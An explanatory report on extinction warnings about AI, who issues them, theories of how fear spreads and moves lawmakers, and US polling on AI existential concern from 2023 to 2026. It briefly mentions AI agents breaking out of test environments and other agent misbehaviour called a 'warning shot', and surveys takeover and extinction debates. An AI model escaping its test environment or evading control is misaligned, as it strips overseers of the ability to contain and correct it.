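# Worst-case predictions about AI: how they shape public opinion and the decisions of elected representatives

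## What worst-case predictions about AI are and who makes them

A worst-case prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public statement that the technology could cause the most extreme harm anyone thinks possible, such as human extinction. Some speakers give a probability, but many do not. Since 2023, researchers, heads of AI companies, company employees and campaigners have made such predictions to newspapers, voters and legislatures, while other researchers have called them groundless or harmful. The size of the danger remains in dispute, but political scientists and pollsters do not need to know it to study how the predictions affect public opinion and whether they change what elected representatives decide.

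In debates about AI, existential risk means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has announced that they have built it, though several companies say they are trying to. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Most proposed laws on catastrophic risk apply to the handful of companies that develop frontier AI.

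### Possible, probable, or certain unless someone acts

People who warn about AI make claims of quite different strength, and a listener can easily take one for another.

The weakest worst-case prediction is that a catastrophe is possible. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, quotes the two posts together, and it is easy to miss that Hubinger's claim is stronger than Coxon's. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go further. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques,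 "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They also write that the situation is not hopeless, because people can still prevent the machine from being built. Their certainty is therefore conditional, and their forecast is also an argument for a ban.

Someone who claims that AI could cause a disaster needs only to describe a route to it that nobody can rule out. A lawmaker can accept that claim and still do nothing, since many terrible things are possible. A claim about how likely the disaster is needs stronger support, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine what could provide it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the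 physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the published figures guesses, which differ between forecasters by a factor of a hundred or more. A forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much either. If someone habitually rounds tiny risks up to 1%, exposing the habit would take roughly a hundred million graded forecasts under one standard scoring rule.

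Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such percentages. This does not mean the risk is small, and they concede that it may be too late by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists. Lawmakers who reject every percentage still have to decide what to do about the risk.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, challenges the mechanism on which the conditional claim depends. He writes that even if a machine were superintelligent and hostile, one would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being, and that he has never seen anyone do so convincingly.

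### Who speaks, and what they have signed

University researchers give the warnings much of their scientific standing. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the neural-network research behind today's AI. On 30 May 2023 both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading companies also signed (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as did Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI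 Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no probability of extinction and proposes no law. The center, a research and advocacy non-profit, wanted to create "common knowledge", so that experts who privately took the danger seriously would learn how many others did too.

Campaign groups tend to ask for more. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The organisers have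 since counted more than 71,000 signatures. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list that starts with economic obsolescence, so a person could sign out of concern for jobs or civil liberties. The word "prohibition" is also open to argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

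On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories. They are a minority of the workforce. By one rough first-day tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

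The letter warned of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but did not use the word "extinction". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he thinks the omission was deliberate and wise, because fewer people would have signed a plainer statement. Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the letter "softpedaling". He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. (His range leaves out the many experts who would give a figure below 2%.) Fewer people will sign a joint statement that describes the worst case exactly, but lawmakers may learn little from a broad list of names about what the signatories expect to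 happen.

People inside the industry had issued warnings before 2026. Three company heads signed the 2023 sentence, and the employees' letter later added more than a thousand names from the workforce. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres once led the campaign for a slowdown, but by summer 2026 some of the companies' own founders and chief scientists were championing it too. When a company head says his product may kill people, listeners may find him credible because he is speaking against his own interest, or they may think he is advertising how powerful the product is.

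The sceptics hold different views. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of test environments came from bad engineering and were "totally preventable". The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, treats AI safety as a separate subject from AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction is a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The sceptics also disagree about what the warnings achieve. LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", while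 Marcus believes that each new warning of doom brings the companies billions more in investment.

### Opinion, worry and voting priority

All these speakers want public support, and all of them can find a poll that shows it. Poll results depend heavily on whether the pollster measured opinions, worries or voting priorities. An opinion is the position a person gives when asked about a subject, such as for or against. A worry is how much the subject troubles that person. A voting priority is an issue that helps decide which candidate the person votes for. Political scientists call an issue's rank among voting priorities its salience. An issue can have almost no salience even when a large majority holds the same opinion on it.

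The American midterm elections of November 2026 show how wide the gap can be between voters' views on AI and what decides their vote. Days before the elections, more than half of US voters in a poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Yet *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) both report that the economy was the top voting issue, and Saad found healthcare and the war with Iran close behind. After the vote, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" among the things that had driven people's choice. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), which quotes him, also reports that when his firm asked which industries Democrats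 should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

A representative who thinks mainly about re-election has good reason to look only at how much priority voters give AI. A voter who dislikes superintelligence but votes on the price of groceries will not punish anyone for inaction on AI. Another representative may feel bound to do what constituents would want on an issue they aren't following, and will look at their opinions. A strategist will be interested in how worried voters are, because an accident or a clever opponent could turn that worry into a priority by the next election.

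How much AI matters to voters depends on what is on the ballot. On the same day that AI came last among reasons for voting, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills. A separate poll in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) had found 72% against an AI data centre in their own community. Voters who worry about AI are also not necessarily worried about extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns that autumn, heard from voters who felt "like the world was spinning faster" and less in their control, but who did not complain about anything specific AI had done. Attributing that mood to extinction warnings would require further evidence.

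### What a poll can show, and what takes an experiment

A poll with a well-drawn sample gives a fair estimate of how the whole population would answer the same question at that moment. Repeated polls show how opinion changes over time, but not why. If fear of AI rises in a month when scientists issue a warning, an AI system hacks a company and a large employer lays off staff, the poll cannot show how much each event contributed to the rise.

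In one July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement, but agreeing that a risk should be a priority is weak evidence of how likely a person thinks it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave to one survey question that year, could fully agree with the statement.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, asking separately about probability, confidence and priority. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate that AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%. Of the 15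 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

Some of that change was probably due to persuasion. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, the speaker was one of the two researchers, and some listeners may have felt they ought to move toward his view. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. They also had no comparison group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk.

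A survey experiment provides that comparison. Researchers might randomly assign 2,000 respondents to read either an extinction warning or a neutral text. This makes the two groups otherwise alike, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the text. But respondents read the warning because they were given it, they usually answer minutes later, and they hear no opposing argument. An effect therefore shows that a message can influence people, but not whether it would do so amid the distractions of ordinary life or last until election day.

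In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different conditions in their normal surroundings. To study lawmakers, they email legislative offices, vary the content at random, and count how many offices open the emails, reply or accept a meeting. This measures behavior instead of stated attitudes, and the offices generally do not know they are being compared. However, these actions are minor compared with a vote, and a staff member may write the reply instead of the lawmaker.

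### From speech to vote

Listing what a lawmaker can do with a worst-case prediction, from the least commitment to the most, makes that distance clearer.

1. Ignore it. Most lawmakers do this with most warnings, on every subject. Silence is hard to interpret: it may mean disbelief, lack of time, or that the warning never arrived.
2. Speak about it, in an interview, a debate or a signed statement. Lieu did so in 2023 by signing the extinction sentence. Leaders outside legislatures do it too: Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that the warning echoed in a speech to the European Parliament, which Ursula von der Leyen gave as president of the European Commission. Speech is cheap and binds nobody.
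3. Hold a hearing. This uses up committee time and puts witnesses on the record. In the US Congress the chair of a committee largely controls its agenda, so a hearing is better evidence of what the chair cares about than of what the members think.
4. Sponsor a bill. The lawmaker's name now stands on a text that opponents can attack line by line. In September 2026, after Coxon's post, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate joined the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Still, most bills in Congress die without a vote, and sponsors know it.
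5. Vote. A recorded vote can cost a lawmaker donors and supporters, and if enough colleagues vote the same way it changes the law.

A lawmaker's place on this ladder shows how far he or she went, but not why. Some lawmakers take the steps out of order. On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a "warning shot". They had already written their laws, so that summer's alarms cannot explain why they took up the subject. They feared for digital infrastructure and the essential systems that run on it, not for humanity's survival. Legislators can vote for the same frontier AI law because they fear extinction, cyberattacks or a hostile local newspaper, and the roll call does not record which.

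## Theories of how fear of a technology spreads and when it moves politicians

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so citizens and legislators who fear one have learned the fear from other people. Psychologists have studied what makes a hazard frightening. Economists and sociologists have studied how alarm spreads, and political scientists have studied when officials respond to it. They worked mostly on nuclear power, chemical waste and health campaigns, long before anyone campaigned against superintelligence. Their theories are more useful here because nobody shaped them to fit the evidence on AI.

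### Dread and neglected odds

Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying how likely a harm is by how bad it would be. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied how other people judge risk and reviewed the research in *Perception of risk* (1987). They consider whether a hazard could kill many people at once, whether they chose to be exposed to it, whether anyone can control it, and whether it is new. These qualities tend to occur together, so Slovic reduced them to two scales, dread and unfamiliarity. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they judge it and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it, even if it has killed few people.

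Nuclear power was the standard example. In *Rating the Risks*, an earlier study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, several groups of lay people and a group of experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. The experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, put it much lower. Lay people's expectations of disaster explained much of the gap. More than a quarter of them expected at least 100,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would immediately kill 3,300 people and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them familiar and did not dread them.

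Human extinction is about as dreadful as an outcome can be, and few people can picture how software would cause it. But many people now use chatbots every day. If Slovic is right, those users should fear AI less than non-users do, and a warning that nobody can control AI should frighten people more than a warning about a familiar harm with a larger expected death toll. A correlation between dread and perceived danger would not show that dread makes a thing seem dangerous, since people may dread it because they already think it dangerous.

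The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a vivid bad outcome frightens people, they concentrate on the outcome and disregard its likelihood. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would hypothetically pay to avoid a penalty. To avoid losing $20, the median person would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Sunstein's own test, which asked 83 law students about hypothetical payments to avoid a cancer risk from arsenic in water, was less conclusive. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average payment by 173% when the questionnaire described the cancer plainly and by 81% when it described the cancer in gruesome detail, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

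For AI, this implies that a warning that gives extinction a 2% chance should produce nearly as much support for regulation as one that gives it 50%, and that arguments between campaigners and sceptics over the figure should change few minds. Sunstein regards such indifference to odds as a failure of reasoning, except when nobody can assign a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI extinction among those exceptions. If they are right, a citizen who ignores experts' guesses about the odds is not obviously making a mistake.

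Slovic himself came to dispute Sunstein's picture of the public. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object in *Fear of Democracy* that it leaves out cultural worldviews. They argue that people tend to fear activities that offend their idea of a good society. If so, the same extinction warning should alarm some groups but not others, depending on what each group already thinks of big companies, markets and government.

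### How alarm grows as it travels

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to explain why a minor accident sometimes causes a national crisis. In their account, the process begins with an event, such as a leak, an accident or a scientific report. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends each drop some of the news, stress the rest and pass it on. People interpret what they hear according to their values and their group's opinions. Some then protest, stop buying a product or demand new rules. The harm from those reactions becomes news, and the process can start again.

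The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed nobody through radiation, but it led to stricter regulation, reduced reactor operation worldwide and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. The damage can also spread to competitors. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

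Public alarm grows with the volume of coverage, its drama, the images its words call up, and open disagreement among experts. It also depends on what people think an event reveals about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm because people understand trains, but a small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that worse is coming. One of their examples of high signal value is an official's resignation on grounds of conscience, which the public may take as evidence that managers are hiding something. Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 is close to this example.

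The framework's weakness is that it can explain both panic and indifference after the fact but does not yet predict which will occur. Kasperson and colleagues, who called it a "fledgling conceptual framework", argue that the same process can also reduce concern, which they call attenuation, and use this to explain why people worry little about radon in their homes. Two of the framework's claims are specific enough to test on AI. Resignations and small but puzzling incidents should raise concern more than their direct harm warrants, and an incident at one company should damage trust in all AI companies.

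### A cascade in numbers

Alarm can also spread among people who reason perfectly well. Suppose a group has to judge whether a new technology is dangerous, and starts with even odds. Each member privately receives one clue, which is right two times in three. They give their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. A clue pointing to danger doubles the odds of danger, and one pointing to safety halves them. Anyone left with even odds follows their own clue.

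| Speaker | Odds of danger from earlier verdicts | Own clue | Odds after own clue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | danger | 2 to 1 | "danger" |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | danger | 4 to 1 | "danger" |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | safe | 2 to 1 | "danger" |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | safe | 2 to 1 | "danger" |

The third speaker has evidence of safety but sensibly gives more weight to the first two speakers, who both said "danger", and says "danger" too. The fourth knows that the third would have said this whatever their clue, so the third verdict adds no information and the fourth is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later speaker, so even when a thousand people agree, their agreement rests on only the first two clues.

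If the technology is safe, the first two clues will both be wrong one time in nine. When they disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Across all possible sequences of clues, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. One person relying on a single clue would be wrong one time in three, so following others helps, but a thousand people who pooled their clues would almost never be wrong.

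The agreement is also fragile. If someone publishes one more clue after the first two verdicts, no more reliable than the rest but pointing to safety, the odds of danger fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose own clue points to safety then faces even odds and can say "safe". The same process also works in reverse, so two early verdicts of "safe" can lead a thousand people with reason to worry to say "safe" as well.

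*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines this informational cascade with two other mechanisms. People protect their reputations by repeating the prevailing view or keeping their doubts to themselves, because dissent would make them look callous or foolish. They also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. A striking event starts people talking, and the talk makes the danger easier to recall. More people then believe in it or pretend to, and the remaining doubters fall silent. Activists who understand this process can start it deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein do not condemn them for that, since a campaign may be the only way to end a silence that everyone privately regrets. The Center for AI Safety had a similar aim when it tried to create "common knowledge" among worried experts.

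Not all real experts fit the table; LeCun, for example, has plenty of his own information and has not followed his fellow prize-winners. Still, the number of signatures on a statement may greatly exceed the number of independent judgements behind it. If people are concerned about AI because they have learned from others, a single credible finding should change what they say both publicly and privately. If they express concern to protect their reputations, their anonymous answers should differ from their signed ones.

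### Fear and the belief that something can be done

Frightened people do not always act. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defences in 1953: listeners stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget the threat and play it down. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some people act on a threat while others avoid thinking about it.

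In Witte's model, listeners first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Otherwise they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger, which researchers call danger control. If they doubt either, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* uses the usual term for this second response, fear control.

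A person can get vaccinated alone, but cannot stop a company from training a model. The most a citizen can usually do is vote, protest or write to a representative, and none of these works unless many others do the same. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three other reasons to expect extinction warnings to fail: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want to mobilise the public through other themes, such as jobs and children, so these reasons also support their strategy. Witte's model implies something narrower. The same extinction warning should win more support when it comes with a believable remedy, and should make people avoid the subject when it does not. Experiments with fearful and hopeful messages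 about AI can test this prediction.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of fear appeals, found them more effective than Witte's model would suggest. It combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, as Witte would expect, but they also helped without such advice. They also worked better when they recommended a single action instead of a lasting habit. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable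 circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired.

Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports Albarracín's warning that studies of fear appeals often compared more frightening content with less frightening content, rather than frightened people with calm ones. She also advised against relying on fear alone. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the much stronger criticism of Gerjo Kok and his colleagues, who hold that such messages work only in very rare cases.

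The critics have a stronger case when researchers measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and generally finds better attitudes and intentions after fear appeals, but only one study measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening message did not increase tetanus vaccination. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combines 13 experiments in which threatening messages greatly frightened participants but had no significant effect on their driving. A warning about extinction may therefore change people's survey answers without leading them to write to their legislators. It is hard to conclude much more from health research, because it mostly examines how people protect themselves, not which laws they support.

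### What moves a politician

Most voters will never study AI safety, and many will take their view from someone they trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller described how this happens. People who follow politics closely hear more messages from politicians and experts. They accept most of what their own side tells them and resist what they recognise as coming from the other side. They answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. Attentive voters in both parties therefore move towards the same position when their leaders agree, and move apart when their leaders split.

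Bannon and Rice signed the same statement in 2025, which gave voters no clear party signal. Zaller's theory implies that this could change quickly. If one party takes up the risk of extinction as a cause and the other mocks it, opinion should divide by party, first among people who follow politics most closely.

Legislators who are worried about a technology still need a bill to pass. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists have been developing, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a "policy window", when an advocate can attach an existing proposal to the current problem. The window soon closes as attention moves on. If Kingdon is right, the bills that advance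 after an extinction warning would be ones already drafted, even if they were written to address cyberattacks or child safety. If no bill were ready, legislators would give speeches and hold hearings instead.

David Mayhew, in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), asked how members of Congress would behave if they cared only about re-election. He concluded that they would advertise themselves, claim credit for benefits and take popular positions. Voters only need to hear a position for it to help a member, so a member can gain from denouncing a danger without passing a law against it.

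Public fear coincided with an election at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein describe the episode as a harmful cascade and consider it unproven that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone. In August 1978 Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents were shouting that he was killing their children. He agreed to relocate 239 families at state expense. Scientists soon suggested that officials had overstated the danger, and Carey softened his language, but the alarm continued. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites, with $1.6 billion over five years. The Environmental Protection Agency had been working on such a law before Love Canal became news, as Kingdon would expect.

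Carey faced identifiable families in one place, with an election weeks away. Mayhew's reasoning suggests that representatives will act on proposed data centres, which have a similar constituency, and mostly make statements about human extinction, which has none. R. Douglas Arnold qualified this reasoning in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), arguing that legislators also worry about opinions that voters do not yet hold strongly but that an opponent could stir up.

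Warnings can also lead to laws without first persuading voters. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues that are low priorities for the public. They think this helps technology lobbyists, but it could also help a scientist who convinces a committee chair. If so, lawmakers who have met the experts are likely to act before their constituents show any interest.

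### Repeated alarms and quarrelling experts

These theories conflict over the effect of repeated warnings. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repeating a statement made it more believable, and Kasperson and colleagues expect a large volume of coverage to increase alarm. Yet Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then steadily declines as memories fade. Kingdon's windows for policy change also close. Companies under attack often bring up the boy who cried wolf, whose false alarms led people to ignore a real one.

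Both sides could be right, since a person may become more convinced that AI is dangerous while thinking about it less each month. Pollsters would have to ask the same people repeatedly about both the danger and its priority to find out. The wording of the prediction should also matter, because listeners can see that a feared event did not happen on time only if the prediction included a date, as in the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Institutions can also sustain public alarm. In 1987, nine years after the Love Canal emergency, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, and by then an expensive federal programme was cleaning them up.

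The theories differ even more clearly on what happens when experts disagree in public. Kasperson and colleagues expect disagreement to increase concern about a risk that people already fear, because people take it as a sign that nobody understands the danger. An experiment by W. Kip Viscusi is consistent with this: given one reassuring and one alarming account, people gave more weight to the alarming one, whether it came from government or industry. In a cascade, by contrast, one credible dissenter may be enough to make others voice their doubts. In Zaller's theory, the effect depends on whether the experts have lined up with political parties. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio could therefore frighten the public, reassure it or split it along party lines.

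## What opinion polls show about fear of AI, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters have to ask the same question for years to learn whether people get used to warnings about AI, and few have done so. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, points out that most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. It takes its own trends in American attitudes to AI from the polling firm YouGov.

YouGov also has the longest comparable series on extinction. It asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", with answers ranging from very to not at all concerned, plus "not sure". In the first round, reported in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (YouGov, 2023), 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov repeated the question in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned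 Are Americans About AI?* gives the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) give later ones.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

### A fall and a recovery

Most of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the margin on a difference between two of them is nearly six points. Chance could easily produce most of the changes from one poll to the next, but not the ten-point fall or the nine-point recovery. The share of concerned Americans was almost the same in the last poll as in the first, three years earlier. The one-sentence extinction statement, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the statement against superintelligence all appeared between those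 two polls.

The order of the questions did not inflate the first figure, so it does not explain the apparent fall in concern. Respondents to that poll had first answered two other questions, one of which quoted an open letter in which technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Within days YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens that took account of comments from journalists and social media users. Respondents first considered whether humanity might end from any cause. They then saw AI in a list with eight other threats, could call extinction by AI impossible, and read about the letter only afterwards. Again 46% were concerned.

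The news may have inflated it instead. Both polls came soon after the open letter, which had called for a pause of at least six months in some AI development. Support for that pause was already falling, from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second for the same wording. Only about a third of the second sample saw that wording, so part of the drop may be chance. Still, both this drop and the longer decline to 36% are consistent with attention fading after an event, as Sunstein observed in people who buy earthquake insurance.

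Growing familiarity with chatbots is a less convincing explanation. Slovic's theory implies that people who use AI should fear it less, but in the second poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, when concern was at its lowest in the series, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were still concerned. Age could account for some of the gap between users and non-users, because regular users in early 2023 were probably younger than average, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned but only 30% of those aged 65 and over.

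That age gap has since disappeared. In spring 2026, 43% of adults under 30 and 44% of those aged 65 and over were concerned. Each group had only two to three hundred respondents, but changes of 17 and 14 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The national total held steady while the two groups moved in opposite directions. Young Americans have not warmed to AI in general, however. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, 47% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 30% of the oldest group.

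Concern about extinction rose again in 2025, as Americans became more negative about AI in general. The share who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was 46% in spring 2026. Between December and March, this share grew by six points, while concern about extinction grew by one. Over the next three months, more people also became very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of face-to-face contact. People who had come to dislike AI for ordinary reasons may have become more willing to believe worst-case predictions about it.

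Workers' fears for their own jobs hardly changed. In five YouGov polls between July 2023 and spring 2026, 34% to 36% of workers were concerned that they would lose work or pay because of AI. Concern about extinction rises and falls more, perhaps because people can't check it against what they see happening, as workers can with fears about their jobs.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

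In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, by 45% to 42%. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The partisan gap seems to have opened late. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a research group, found that Americans' political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI. All the traits in its statistical model together explained only 8% of the differences in people's concern. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about extinction. The figure for independents was lower partly because 22% of them were not sure.

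By September the parties were further apart. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First poll for *Politico* in which 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Opinion was more divided on a broader question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives probably makes the change since spring look faster than it was, because self-described liberals and conservatives tend to differ more than the parties' supporters do.

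Zaller's theory predicts a split like this when party leaders take opposite sides, and Trump had dismissed warnings of existential risk. If conservatives had simply followed him, their concern should have fallen, but it stayed level. Perhaps events made everyone more concerned, and Trump's message offset that among conservatives. Liberals may also have come to see AI as a product of big companies they already distrusted, as Kahan, Slovic and colleagues would expect.

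The partisan gap on regulation is older, but majorities in both parties want more of it. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that government had done too little to regulate AI. By June and July the figures were 80% and 58%. A Republican legislator who votes for AI regulation is therefore not going against most Republican voters.

### How the question makes the number

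Between August 2025 and September 2026, pollsters reported that anywhere from 16% to 73% of Americans saw AI as a danger to humanity's survival. Opinion changed during that time, but most of the spread comes from differences in the questions pollsters asked.

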